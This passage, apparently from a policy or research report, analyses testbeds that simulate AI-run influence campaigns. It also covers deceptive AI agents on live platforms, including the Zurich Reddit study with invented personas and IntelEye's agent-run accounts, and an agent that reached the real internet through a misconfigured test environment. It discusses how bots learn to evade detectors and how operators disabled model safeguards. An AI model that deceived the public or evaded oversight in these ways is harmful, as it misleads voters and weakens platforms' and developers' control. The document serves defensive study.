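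Detectors trained on older data from real platforms did poorly. One that used behavioural features reached an F1 score of 0.559, and one built on the language model Llama 3.1 70B, given a few examples in its prompt, reached 0.484. Retraining them on data from the experiment raised the scores to 0.723 and 0.749, but that data came from the same four campaigns as the test accounts. The improvement is therefore close to a best case, in which the rehearsed attack and the later one are identical, whereas defenders preparing for an election would have to guess what the attacker will do.

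In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained detectors on real Twitter data and tested them on simulated botnets. They also built a botnet whose network looked more like a human one, and four of the five detectors that analyse networks did worst on it. One of those four was 80.5% accurate on bots simulated with OASIS, the platform under IO Factory, 72.7% on BotSim-24 and 61.9% on the new botnet. A simulated attacker can evidently expose a weakness that real training data left in place. How much effort a platform should spend on fixing that weakness depends on whether any real campaign exploits it, which these tests don't show.

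### Moderation, feed changes and counter-messages

After a platform detects accounts, it must do something about them, and there is far less evidence on this step than on detection. Both Olejnik and colleagues and Buitrago López and colleagues leave testing defences to future work.

The matched-baseline method would extend to such tests quite easily. Researchers would run the campaign once with the defence and once without, each against its own baseline, and compare the lifts:

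share prevented = 1 − (lift with the defence / lift without it)

If, to use invented numbers, a campaign achieved a lift of 0.30 against an unprotected population and 0.18 when moderators removed some of its accounts, the defence would have prevented 40% of the effect. The ratio of the two lifts depends much less than a single lift does on settings such as λ, the rate of belief change in IO Factory, because a higher λ would raise both lifts in about the same proportion. A testbed that cannot measure how persuasive a campaign is might therefore still compare two moderation policies.

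This works for defences that change what people see. Removing an account or altering the feed rule changes who encounters which post, and the testbed records every encounter. *Inoculation*, preparing people in advance to recognise manipulation, is supposed to change how they respond to what they see. To simulate it in IO Factory, researchers would have to choose how much a warning lowers a user's susceptibility, and the result would mostly follow from that choice. If a language model plays the warned user instead, the result depends on how well the model imitates someone who has been warned.

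Counter-messaging has the same problem, as Nasim, Gilani and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Influence Dynamics with LLM Agents*, unintentionally illustrate. In their simulator, a red agent spreads misinformation in a fictitious country and a blue agent rebuts it. Both broadcast to a population of simple rule-driven users. The blue agent has a limited budget and pays more for stronger messages. The red agent has no budget limit, but its strongest messages carry a penalty when they reach users who firmly support the other side. Users also influence each other through a standard rule from opinion research. If a user's opinion x and a neighbour's opinion y, both between 0 and 1, differ by less than a threshold ε, the user moves part of the way:

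new x = x + μ × (y − x)

Here μ sets how far the user moves. In an example with invented values, a user is at 0.3, a neighbour is at 0.7 and μ is 0.25. If ε is 0.5, the user moves to 0.4 and the neighbour to 0.6. If ε is 0.3, neither moves. Whether a correction can spread from people who accept it to people who don't therefore depends on the value of ε that the researcher enters. The model that writes each message also rates its strength. Nasim and colleagues present the tool with a sample graph and do not report which counter-strategies work.

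In one of the Murcia campaigns, replies to a dominant story reduced agreement with it. The replies came from the attacker, and the campaign's design included distorting facts, so the experiment doesn't show whether truthful counter-messaging would work as well. If it did, a defender would still face an awkward choice about whether to use it, because a large group of accounts that replies to every post expressing a certain view looks much like an influence operation. Schroeder and colleagues accept defensive agents only with clear labels and independent oversight, and warn that a government could use them to suppress dissent.

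Simulated users can hardly test user reports as a defence, because a language model playing a user might notice quite different things from a person. In the DartPost experiment, 47% of the accounts that received a single report were bots, as were 86% of those with four reports, although that group had only seven accounts. Nobody reported 228 of the 305 accounts, and 38 of those 228 were bots. The participants and the automated detectors tended to flag different accounts, so reports are a useful addition to automated detection.

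### How simulated people differ from real ones

A simulated population can resemble a real one in its starting opinions or in how those opinions change. Starting opinions are much easier to check, because a researcher can ask a model to answer a survey in character and compare the answers with those of real respondents. Olejnik and colleagues cite earlier work with simulated participants and conclude that it shows both promise and limits. But a simulated population could match a survey exactly and still respond to a campaign differently from real people. A proper validation would show the same posts to people and to their simulated counterparts and compare how their opinions change. Neither IO Factory nor the Murcia system has gone through such a test.

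IO Factory's measure of persuasion is partly circular, because simulated beliefs change in proportion to ratings by Gemma, the same model that writes the operators' posts. If Gemma overrates posts that contain statistics, operators who quote statistics will seem to succeed. Olejnik and colleagues plan a comparison with human judgements, which would reveal such a bias. It would still not show how far the posts change people's beliefs, because people can judge a post persuasive without changing their own minds. The Murcia experiments raise a similar doubt, since Gemini both writes the posts and answers the questions about belief.

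The choice of model also affects how easily a simulated population is persuaded. In the election scenario that Chen and colleagues simulated, agents running on Claude drifted only about a third as far as agents running on the other models. How persuadable real voters are doesn't depend on which model a researcher uses, so without human data showing which model is closest, there is no good reason to prefer one of these results to another.

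Real campaigns give some idea of how much the simulations may differ from reality. Schroeder and colleagues cite the Twitter operation that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran around the 2016 US election. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. In the main IO Factory experiments, about 49% of simulated users had some recorded interaction with an operator, and operators made up a much larger share of accounts than in any ordinary campaign. Schroeder and colleagues attribute the Russian operation's limits to human labour, blunt messages and slow adjustment, and expect language models to remove those limits. They may be right, but the prediction needs evidence from real people, which a shift in simulated beliefs cannot provide.

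The networks can be unrealistic too. When Bu and colleagues examined bots from OASIS and two other simulators, fewer than 2% of pairs could reach each other through any chain of follows. In the research on human networks that they cite, about 92% of pairs are within five steps. A rumour will spread very differently through isolated clusters than it would on Facebook. IO Factory lets researchers configure its follower network, so it doesn't necessarily have this flaw.

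### Why realism helps both sides

More realism would fix many of these defects but also make the testbed more dangerous. If simulated voters responded exactly as real ones do, an election authority could find out which rumours to prepare for, but a propagandist could use the same results to choose which to spread. A crude simulation is of little use to either, so on this view no level of realism gives defenders the benefit without the risk.

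The argument holds for a testbed that is equally realistic in every respect. But researchers choose which parts to make realistic, and different parts matter for different purposes.

| What the testbed copies closely | Use to a defender | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| How people respond to messages | Judging which campaigns would do harm, testing warnings and corrections | Choosing messages that work |
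| How ordinary users post and interact | Measuring how often a detector flags innocent people | Making accounts less conspicuous |
| How operators organise themselves | Examples for training detectors | A model for running a campaign |
| How the platform ranks and removes posts | Comparing feed rules and moderation policies | Practice at avoiding removal |

The simulated operators in Orlando and colleagues' study mostly re-shared one another's posts, which left a pattern that a detector could find whether or not any reader believed the posts. This is the best reason to expect results about detection to carry over to real platforms, even if results about persuasion do not. A research group studying detection could therefore concentrate on making its operators and ordinary users realistic, and leave out beliefs.

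These results call for caution, however, because the simulated operators had no moderators to hide from. IO Factory's score for coordinated posting was 1.000 in every run of both main experiments. Catching such operators is an easy test for a detector. Schroeder and colleagues expect malicious swarms to vary their language and timing because older detectors look for accounts that behave alike.

The simulated audience also shapes how adaptive operators behave. In the most organised condition of the USC experiment, operators reviewed how their posts had performed before planning the next ones. If simulated users reward the wrong posts, operators will learn habits that would fail on a real platform, and a detector will train on those habits. This problem matters little for operators that follow a fixed plan, but it matters most for adaptive swarms, which are the reason for building the testbeds.

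Estimating false alarms also requires realistic ordinary users. Real fans, activists and party members often promote the same hashtags and re-share each other's posts. A detector developed using only simulated users who rarely do this might perform well in the laboratory and then flag real fan clubs. Bu and colleagues avoid part of the problem by combining simulated bots with records of real people. But those people never interacted with the bots, and a detector may distinguish the two groups by differences in how their data was produced.

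Modelling opinions crudely doesn't make a testbed harmless either. The bots in the DartPost experiment had practised on simulated users whose opinions moved towards the content they saw by a weighted average, which is about as simple as a model of persuasion can be. Yet when the bots moved to a platform with real people, eight of the ten detector versions trained on other data scored below 0.6, and the other two flagged nearly every account. Part of the reason may be that DartPost was unfamiliar to all the detectors, since those the bots had never practised against also did badly. But if practice at evading detection does carry over, a testbed without realistic persuasion can still help bots get past detectors on real platforms, even if it can't help them find more persuasive messages.

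### When the audience is software

A simulated audience is closer to the real one when a campaign targets AI systems. Olejnik and colleagues distinguish human-facing exposure, where a person sees a post in a feed or a search, from machine-facing exposure, where an AI agent reads the post while browsing or summarising, or a developer includes it in the training data for a later model. Schroeder and colleagues warn that fabricated online chatter could enter models this way. Olejnik and colleagues have not yet simulated machine-facing exposure but list it as a possible extension of IO Factory.

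When the audience is an AI model, the simulated user and the real target can be the same model. If a test shows that an agent built on Gemma reports a few planted posts as the general view, the result applies fairly directly to products that use that version of Gemma in a similar way. The circularity in IO Factory also becomes less serious, since Gemma's rating of a post at least comes from a member of the intended audience. However, a model may rate a post as persuasive without acting on it.

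The experiments by Chen and colleagues seem much more informative about how GPT-5.5 agents deal with one another than about voters, for whom the agents are a doubtful substitute. The best-supported result, the drop in cooperation in the repeated game, is also the most relevant here, and it may interest companies that let software agents negotiate with each other.

Those experiments differ somewhat from commercial use, because their agents were playing characters, whereas a commercial assistant works for a customer under different instructions. Claude also differed greatly from the other models, which suggests that results for one model may not hold for its next version.

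A smaller gap between the test and the real target helps both attackers and defenders. An attacker who can download the target model can practise on it any number of times without being noticed, which is impossible with a human audience. A developer who finds the same weakness can retrain the model or filter its inputs, which nobody can do to an electorate. The case for building simulated attackers may therefore be stronger for machine audiences than for human ones, if the developer learns of the weakness early enough to fix it.

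### Safer substitutes

Defenders can get part of the benefit without autonomous operators, most obviously by studying archives of real campaigns. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) analysed the botnet behind the Fox8-23 records when researchers had little else to study besides 23 Twitter accounts that openly described themselves as bots. Archives of conventional bots are far larger. TwiBot-22 has close to a million labelled accounts, according to *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026).

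A small archive can be enough to train a detector if it covers the right campaign. Wang and colleagues' detector still reached an F1 score of 0.895 when given only a tenth of the labelled training accounts from Fox8-23. Archives also contain real operators and users, so researchers don't have to question whether a simulator imitated them accurately.

Archives of past campaigns go out of date. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* reports that in 2017 existing classifiers failed badly on a newer generation of bots designed to look human, and the detectors in the DartPost experiment had similar trouble. Archives also contain only campaigns that somebody caught, so a detector trained on them may keep missing the kinds that have escaped detection.

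Scripted bots, which follow fixed rules, have the opposite strengths. Researchers know which accounts belong to the campaign and can repeat an attack as often as they like. The operators in the Murcia experiments are close to this type. Scripted bots are good enough to test whether a change to the feed reduces exposure, or whether a detector works at all, and they give attackers little that is new. But stopping them is no evidence that a detector can stop agents that change their behaviour in response, so researchers should treat this as a first test that a detector must pass before harder ones.

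Fictional topics reduce a different risk. Posts supporting a candidate who doesn't exist are useless to a real campaign, even if the complete logs become public. A fictional topic also has a scientific advantage, because the language model's training data contains nothing about it that could bias the results. Studies of coordination lose almost nothing by using a fictional topic, but studies of persuasion lose more, since real voters have loyalties and memories that affect how they see a real candidate. However, a fictional topic only makes the posts safer to release. Anyone who has the software can replace the fictitious candidate with a real one, which may be why Nasim and colleagues set their simulator in a fictitious country and also kept their detailed prompts out of the code.

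None of these substitutes can show how an AI-run campaign changes once a defence starts to work against it. Studying that requires operators that adapt, which is probably the strongest reason for building them.

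## Research agents on live platforms

Researchers could settle many of their doubts about simulated audiences by running agents among real people. A university team did this on Reddit without telling users, and an Israeli company says it gave agents control of about a thousand working social media accounts as a test. An earlier project, CounterCloud, came close to doing the same but kept its output off public platforms. The people behind all three said they wanted to understand or expose AI manipulation, so their stated aims do little to distinguish research from a real operation, and their actions matter more.

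### CounterCloud

CounterCloud was a system that wrote political counter-propaganda automatically. IT World Canada reported that a cybersecurity professional using the name Nea Paw built it in 2023 in less than two months. It used OpenAI's tools, including ChatGPT, and cost under $400 a month to run. Paw gave the model articles and had it produce opposing narratives, then write many versions of the same article in different styles.

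In a video about the project, Paw said that talking about AI disinformation is easy and that the aim was to build a system that produces it and see it work in the real world. But Paw gave the articles and posts to the magazine *WIRED* instead of publishing them, so no members of the public mistook them for the work of a journalist or an ordinary user.

Keeping the output private barely weakened the demonstration. Paw wanted to show that one person could automate this kind of writing cheaply, and samples and a monthly bill are enough to judge that. They don't show whether the articles would have persuaded anyone, and the $400 bill leaves out the cost of finding an audience, which a real campaign would also have had to pay.

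Boucher, who wrote a commentary on the project, thinks it is prudent to assume that governments had already built or tested similar systems. He adds that this one luckily ran in an "apparently controlled setting". The word "apparently" is needed because Paw is anonymous, so nobody outside the project can inspect the accounts and logs that would show whether everything stayed private.

### The Zurich experiment

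The Zurich experiment took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that a team from the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to post AI-written replies there from November 2024 to March 2025. In *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, 404 Media put the total at more than a thousand comments.

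Vice's *AI chatbots secretly ran a mind control experiment on Reddit* reports that a separate program scanned users' profiles for personal information, which the researchers used to tailor the replies and make them more persuasive. Some accounts also had invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. In a statement in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers said that they had checked every comment by hand to make sure it was not harmful. The accounts were therefore less independent than the operator agents in IO Factory, which publish without a person approving each post.

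The researchers never told forum members that they were reading AI-generated text, because disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible". eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that they informed the moderators by email afterwards. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the importance of the topic justified it. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025.

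Reddit said it had not known about the experiment. Its automated spam filters nevertheless shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts the team created, according to Administrata's repost of the 404 Media report. A shadowban hides an account's posts from other users without telling its owner. The bans are mildly reassuring about Reddit's defences, but they complicate the results because hidden comments cannot persuade anyone.

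The university's ethics commission investigated and gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It declined the moderators' request to block publication, which it considered outside its powers. It also called the risks minimal and wrote that "suppressing publication is not proportionate to the importance of the insights". Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the project an "improper and highly unethical experiment", and the company prepared legal demands against the researchers, as 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university then said that the researchers themselves had decided not to publish the results and that it would review how it assesses such studies, according to the statement in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). By 30 April,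 the team's draft was no longer publicly available at its original address.

The commission's view that the risks were minimal is hard to defend. The researchers could not find out how the comments had affected members without asking them, and the members did not know they had taken part. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University pointed out that members may stop trusting that they are talking to people, which would undermine the forum's purpose. Checking individual comments could not prevent that harm.

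The researchers' choice of forum gave them a better argument. Members of r/changemyview ask for arguments against their own views, so they had in a sense invited persuasion, though from people rather than AI agents. When someone writes that they survived a sexual assault, readers treat the experience as evidence. A member who changed their mind because an agent made that claim had relied on something that never happened.

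The moderators also disputed that the experiment was necessary. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on posts downloaded from the same forum, so no member unknowingly encountered an AI. This is much safer, but it can't fully replace a live experiment, because the person who wrote an archived post never reads the model's reply, so they can't say whether it changed their mind.

However, the researchers could have asked the moderators first. The moderators said they had previously helped more than a dozen research teams, and telling them about the study would not have shown members which comments came from a model. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article goes further, borrowing an idea from the ethicist Sissela Bok: people can agree to a type of secret without knowing its details, as a society may accept that its army keeps war plans. The researchers could have asked members in general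 terms whether they would accept deceptive posts for research. The commenter suspects that most would have refused, but rightly adds that a likely refusal does not excuse failing to ask.

In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias condemn the Zurich study but defend experiments conducted openly. The DartPost experiment comes closer to this model because its bots interacted only with recruited participants. Such participants may behave less naturally than members of an established forum. This is a real scientific drawback, but it does not justify experimenting on people who never agreed to take part.

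### IntelEye

In September 2026, *The New York Times* reported on AI-run influence campaigns that officials and security researchers had traced to Israel, Iran and China. One was traced to IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company whose founders had worked for the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China, Iran, Israeli groups weaponize AI for first-of-their-kind social media influence campaigns* (2026).

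IntelEye's co-founder Maor Sellek said the company bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them to agents built on DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download and modify. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. Adelson (2026) reports in *Disturbing and Particularly Dangerous*, a Hebrew article for the news site ynet, that the model chose the topics and wrote the texts. Ahead of the Israeli election due on 27 October, some accounts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him. The agents also commented on posts to increase engagement, though Sellek said they had little success.

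Sellek denied that this was a campaign. He describes the work in The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots* as defensive research "to understand how models with insufficient safeguards could be misused" and to improve detection. Adelson also reports that a founder admitted the company should, in hindsight, have told the platforms. Meta described the activity as an apparent coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts and said it had removed most of them automatically.

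The agents posted on both sides of the election, which fits Sellek's explanation, since a company with a political goal would normally choose one side. But a company that wanted to show prospective clients what its agents could do might also have them argue for both sides, and so might someone who wanted to inflame the debate. The agents' lack of success is even weaker evidence, because real campaigns often fail too.

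How IntelEye used its data would be more informative. Developers of detectors have few accounts that they know to be AI agents, and IntelEye had a complete list of about a thousand. If the company gave that list to the platforms when the test ended, along with a record of how the agents behaved, its claim to have been improving detection would be much more credible. The press reports don't mention a handover.

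The company also did not need a live election to answer much of its question. It could have observed whether DeepSeek agents would create deceptive political posts on a closed platform, as Chen and colleagues did with several models, including one from DeepSeek. A live test can also show whether real platforms catch the agents, but only the platforms know which accounts they caught and why, so their cooperation would have made the experiment more useful as well as more acceptable.

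The reports also disagree about timing. The *New York Times* article in The Indian Express places IntelEye's activity in the summer, but Adelson writes that it attracted attention early in the year. The company's explanation would fit a short test better than months of activity.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes another Israeli network that is easy to confuse with IntelEye's agents, but does not name the company behind it. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts, many of them automated accounts that used AI to write comments and make the network's main accounts look popular. The number of accounts and the method resemble what Sellek described.

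The targets do not match. Meta lists audiences in France, the United Kingdom, Australia, Iran, Togo, Gabon, Angola and the United States, but not in Israel. Meta also believes the network worked for several paying clients. *The Times of Israel* treats the two as separate campaigns, which seems the better reading. It notes that *The New York Times* apparently had no information of its own about Meta's network, so its reporting cannot settle who ran that network. If IntelEye was behind both, its claim that it does not run influence campaigns would be very hard to believe.

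### Agents that get out by accident

An agent can also reach the live internet by accident. Meta disclosed in the same report that a pre-release version of its model Muse Spark 1.1 had interacted with a real website during a security test because another company's test environment was misconfigured. Meta says it has fixed the problem. The test concerned hacking rather than propaganda, but operator agents in a badly configured testbed could reach the live internet in the same way.

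IO Factory combined preset limits on its agents with a simulated platform. An instruction to stay within limits works only if the model follows it. A simulated platform with no connection to a real one gives stronger protection, because the agent cannot post outside it even if it tries.

Researchers who use a commercial model, as Buitrago López and colleagues did with Gemini, normally cannot isolate a testbed completely because they need a connection to the company that runs the model. They can restrict the testbed to that one connection and keep real account details out of it. Open models, which companies cannot shut off, are the easiest to study in isolation because a team can download them, run them on its own machines and cut the connection altogether.

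### What separates research from an operation

Platform rules against deception apply even to accounts run with good intentions. The Zurich accounts and IntelEye's accounts both hid who was behind them, as covert campaigns do.

Neither project is known to have pushed the public in one direction. The Zurich accounts argued against whatever opinion a member had posted, so the study was closer to an experiment on individual persuasion than to a campaign. This difference matters for the risk to an election, but much less to someone who replied sincerely to an invented rape survivor, because the research deceived that person just as an influence operation would have.

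It is more useful to look at the safeguards that a project had, and at whether anyone outside it could confirm them.

| Safeguard | CounterCloud | Zurich experiment | IntelEye | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Output apparently kept private | None: live forum | None: live accounts | Very difficult without the project's logs |
| Consent of the people exposed | Not needed if nobody was exposed | None | None reported | Ask participants or moderators |
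| Notice to the platform | Not needed if nothing was posted | Moderators told afterwards, Reddit unaware | None beforehand, by the founder's account | Ask the platform |
| Prior review | None known | University approval | None reported | Ask the reviewing body |
| Publication of results | Samples and a video | Draft shared, then withdrawn | None reported | Look for the results |

CounterCloud had the least formal oversight but apparently deceived no members of the public. The Zurich team deceived people for months, even though it had university approval and checked every comment. Prior review therefore doesn't guarantee that the public won't be deceived, and containment seems to be the most important safeguard. Researchers don't need anyone's consent if their agents interact only with simulated users, but they depend much more on the other safeguards if the agents interact with real people.

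Consent is particularly difficult to obtain on an open platform. Researchers could ask the person an agent replies to, but anyone else may read the exchange. Moderators can allow a study in their forum but cannot consent for every member. IntelEye's accounts took part in a national political debate, where no moderator could have consented for everyone who saw the posts. Researchers simulating that kind of campaign can probably obtain meaningful consent only in a closed forum with recruited participants.

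Notifying the platform is much easier. Researchers can inform a few people there who do not work on detection and give them a sealed list of accounts to open afterwards, so that the platform does not look for the accounts and spoil the experiment. Security testers handle a similar problem by agreeing rules of engagement with a system's owner in advance. Notice also leaves a dated record, so a company found to be running such accounts cannot simply call them research after the fact.

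Outsiders can confirm some of these safeguards more easily than others. A platform can say whether anyone notified it, and a university can confirm that it approved a study, although approval doesn't show that the review was thorough. Anyone can see whether a study was published, but publication comes too late to protect the people in the experiment. Outsiders can prove a breach of containment by finding one live account, but containment itself is hard to confirm because a search may miss well-hidden accounts.

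IntelEye's defence depends on why it ran the agents, which is the hardest thing to verify. The company could support its explanation by releasing a test plan written before the accounts went live, giving the agents' instructions to an independent examiner, and showing what it did with the results. A contract with a political client would be evidence against that explanation.

Somebody would still have to examine the evidence. Israel's security agency Shin Bet reportedly declined to track domestic influence campaigns before the election and left the task to the police. The Times of Israel's *Shin Bet chief said refusing to track domestic bot-powered election influence campaigns* reports that the police lack the technology to do this and have asked private companies for help. If any of those companies run their own agents, the police would need to know before relying on them.

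## What real operators already have and what a release would add

In 2026, anyone with a modest budget can download a capable language model, rent a server and buy fake social media accounts. The danger of publishing an operator agent therefore depends on how much the release would add to what attackers already have. This addition is the *marginal risk* of the release:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

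Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They were writing about models whose weights anyone can download, but their six steps also suit a testbed:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attacker is and what they want to do.
2. Establish what that attacker can already do without the release.
3. List the defences that already exist.
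4. Look for evidence that the release would add to the harm.
5. Judge how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions, and how uncertain the answer is.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on the misuse of open models and found too little evidence to say how much these models added to older technology.

The method has a weakness when many groups use it one after another, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases each make campaigns 5% more harmful, every group can truthfully call its contribution small, yet together they raise the harm by 63%. A group can guard against this by also comparing its work with the tools available at a fixed date, such as two years earlier.

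The fourth step is also difficult for anything really new. Nobody has observed a campaign that uses an unreleased tool, and it is tempting to mistake this lack of evidence for a low risk. Researchers can get further by asking what holds present campaigns back. Suppose an account can post only so often before a platform notices it. Then:

posts published = the smaller of (posts written) and (working accounts × posts per account)

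A release is most dangerous when it supplies what the attacker lacks. For example, a hypothetical operator whose model writes 50,000 posts a day can publish only 2,000 of them if it has 200 working accounts that can each post 10 times a day. A faster text generator wouldn't raise that number, but a way to keep twice as many accounts working would double it. Real campaigns are messier, since better writing may also help an account survive.

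### What state campaigns have

The first state campaigns reported to rely on operator agents came to light in September 2026. According to a *New York Times* report in The Indian Express, state-backed operators in Iran and China built agents from Chinese open-weight models. The agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with posts. US officials said that in most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally prevent this. A News, which summarises the same report, adds that agents handled nearly the entire process and that the campaigns were relatively crude.

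Meta describes what is very probably the same Iranian network, with 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts that had about 79,400 followers. It says the account owners posed as Americans in cities such as San Diego and Atlanta. But Meta does not mention agents and says only that AI generated some of the content, so the claim that agents ran the accounts rests on officials and researchers whom *The New York Times* did not name.

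As a rough comparison, The Record reports that Meta removed about 300 accounts and pages belonging to an earlier Iranian network late in 2025, when about 41,000 accounts followed the network's Instagram personas. The later network had almost twice as many followers with about an eighth as many accounts, so any contribution AI made to that growth did not come from running more accounts.

Some Chinese operators use American models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns that used ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that a private technology company working for provincial governments in China ran one of them. The company's staff posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins, and their internal reports discussed at length how to keep accounts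 credible and avoid detection. OpenAI could not tell why they chose an American model when China's strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese models that operators run themselves. Another Chinese company, GoLaxy, seems to have used generative AI to build operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to leaked documents described in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025).

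The security company Recorded Future reported in 2025 that Russia's CopyCop network had more than 300 websites and used its own copies of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, to write for them. Because CopyCop runs the model itself, no AI company could end the operation by closing an account.

*Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared articles that a Russia-linked website published before and after it adopted AI. After the change, the site published more and covered a wider range of topics, and readers in a survey experiment found the newer articles about as persuasive as the older ones. AI apparently let the site expand without losing quality, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that the site's owners changed their budget or priorities at the same time.

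States also use AI for office work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude. In one, people working within or for three Iranian propaganda institutions used Claude to produce doctrine manuals, plans and databases of targets. Anthropic thinks this work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office.

### What firms and individuals have

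Commercial firms already sell much of what a testbed contains. Anthropic traced one network to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The network had about 70 invented news sites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts that posted comments. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and took different political sides, apparently depending on who was paying.

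Anthropic linked another platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The platform managed about a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters and used census and electoral data to divide its targets among all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its operators used Claude to build the dashboards that ran the accounts. In an earlier commercial operation, described by Candid.Technology, operators also used Claude to decide when each account should comment, like or share. Firms therefore had working coordination software before any of the four simulation studies appeared.

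Individuals can now automate a good deal too. One person in rural Bangladesh wrote a program that used Claude to fabricate news in batches of 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts and produced at least 300 false stories, intended for livestreams aimed at Awami League party supporters with limited literacy. In Kenya, one person produced political posts in batches of 50 and used the same template to advertise shops.

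Olejnik's *AI Propaganda Factories with Language Models* (2025) shows that an individual can produce propaganda without a commercial service. He found that small models running on ordinary hardware can write coherent political messages in the voice of an assigned persona, and that a program can check the results without human raters. He concludes that small actors, as well as large ones, can fully automate production. He did not test whether people would read or believe the messages.

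None of this shows how common AI-run campaigns are. Anthropic chose to report its most notable cases, and neither it nor OpenAI can observe an operator who runs an open model privately. Published counts also depend on what qualifies as using AI. *Why Europe's Safeguards Against AI Disinformation Won't Stop Russia's Next Move* (Mako, 2026) reports that the European Union's diplomatic service found AI tools in a quarter of the foreign operations it detected in 2025. Meta found generative AI in every network in its August 2026 report, but an AI-generated profile photo was enough to count.

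### Governments that want to use these agents themselves

Democratic governments are potential users too. In *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Yayboke argues that the United States should use AI agents in offensive information operations abroad. In his view, rivals already attack with AI, while American commentators think too much about defence and about what to say. He considers the choice of audience and timing just as important as the content. Agents could map a closed online environment such as China's or Russia's, find out which sources matter there, watch for changes, suggest when and where to post, and write the posts.

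Yayboke would ban domestic use and any content that encourages or excuses harm to civilians, and would require human control at several points in the process. These limits would rule out some of the worst uses. But Americans can read and re-share posts written for foreigners, so a ban on domestic use would not keep the material from them. He also writes that the United States "does not have to play fair" against foreign targets, which would allow a great deal of deception.

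Yayboke's argument assumes that such operations work. He gives the Emperor Augustus as an example of success but cites no modern campaign with a measured effect. It makes sense to study a method because rivals use it, but their use is a poor reason to copy it if nobody knows whether they gain anything. Yayboke is chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, which may give him a commercial interest in the tools he recommends.

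Other sources also point to official interest in AI propaganda. Biddle (2025) reports in *Pentagon Document* that the United States wants to acquire machine-learning technology for overseas propaganda campaigns. Schneier (2025), in *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran*, relays an assessment that the Israeli government, or a subcontractor it closely supervised, was running the operation. Anthropic also linked one of its nine cases to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a US partner. The operator in that case ran about 300 influencer accounts and wrote testimony for other people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council.

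This makes the first of Kapoor and colleagues' steps harder. Yayboke suggests simulating thousands of outcomes before an operation to reduce the risk to civilians, and a testbed built for defenders could serve that purpose well. The same simulation could help a government choose the most effective campaign. A research group that considers only hostile states as attackers would miss this use. The group might not object to it, but the people targeted by the campaign probably would.

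### What attackers still lack

Text is no longer scarce for any of these operators. An audience still is, as five of the networks that Meta removed suggest.

| Origin and audience | Accounts and Pages removed | Advertising | Followers | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, to France and other Western countries (the Burke Institute) | 24 | $6,400 | About 200 on Facebook and 200 on Instagram | Photos, videos and biographies of invented experts |
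| Ukraine and Bulgaria, to the US and Europe | 88 | None reported | About 500 on Instagram | Articles for invented news sites |
| Iran, to the US | 35 | None reported | About 79,400 on Instagram | Some of the posts |
| Israel, to eight countries for paying clients | 1,263 | $100 | About 32,500 on Facebook and 248,000 on Instagram | Automated comments |
| France and Spain, to France and West and Central Africa | 38 | $21,400 | About 184,200 on Facebook and 5,400 on Instagram | Not specified |

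The Burke Institute's operators used AI most elaborately, giving invented analysts matching photographs, videos and careers, but attracted very few followers. The Iranian network relied on memes and attracted far more. The comparison is loose because the networks ran for different periods and followers can be fake. OpenAI's tip may also have led Meta to the Burke network before it could grow.

Operators can easily buy fake accounts but struggle to keep them. Meta disabled more than 575,000 dormant Facebook accounts that had been mass-produced, mostly in Pakistan, to supply scammers. Some profiles in the France and Spain network appear to have come from similar account farms. When IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts for its test, only about a tenth worked. Meta says it identified the networks in its report through their behaviour, technical traces and connections, which AI cannot easily disguise.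 Meta is assessing its own defences and can't count the networks it missed, but the Chinese operators' preoccupation with account safety suggests that they also saw detection as a serious obstacle.

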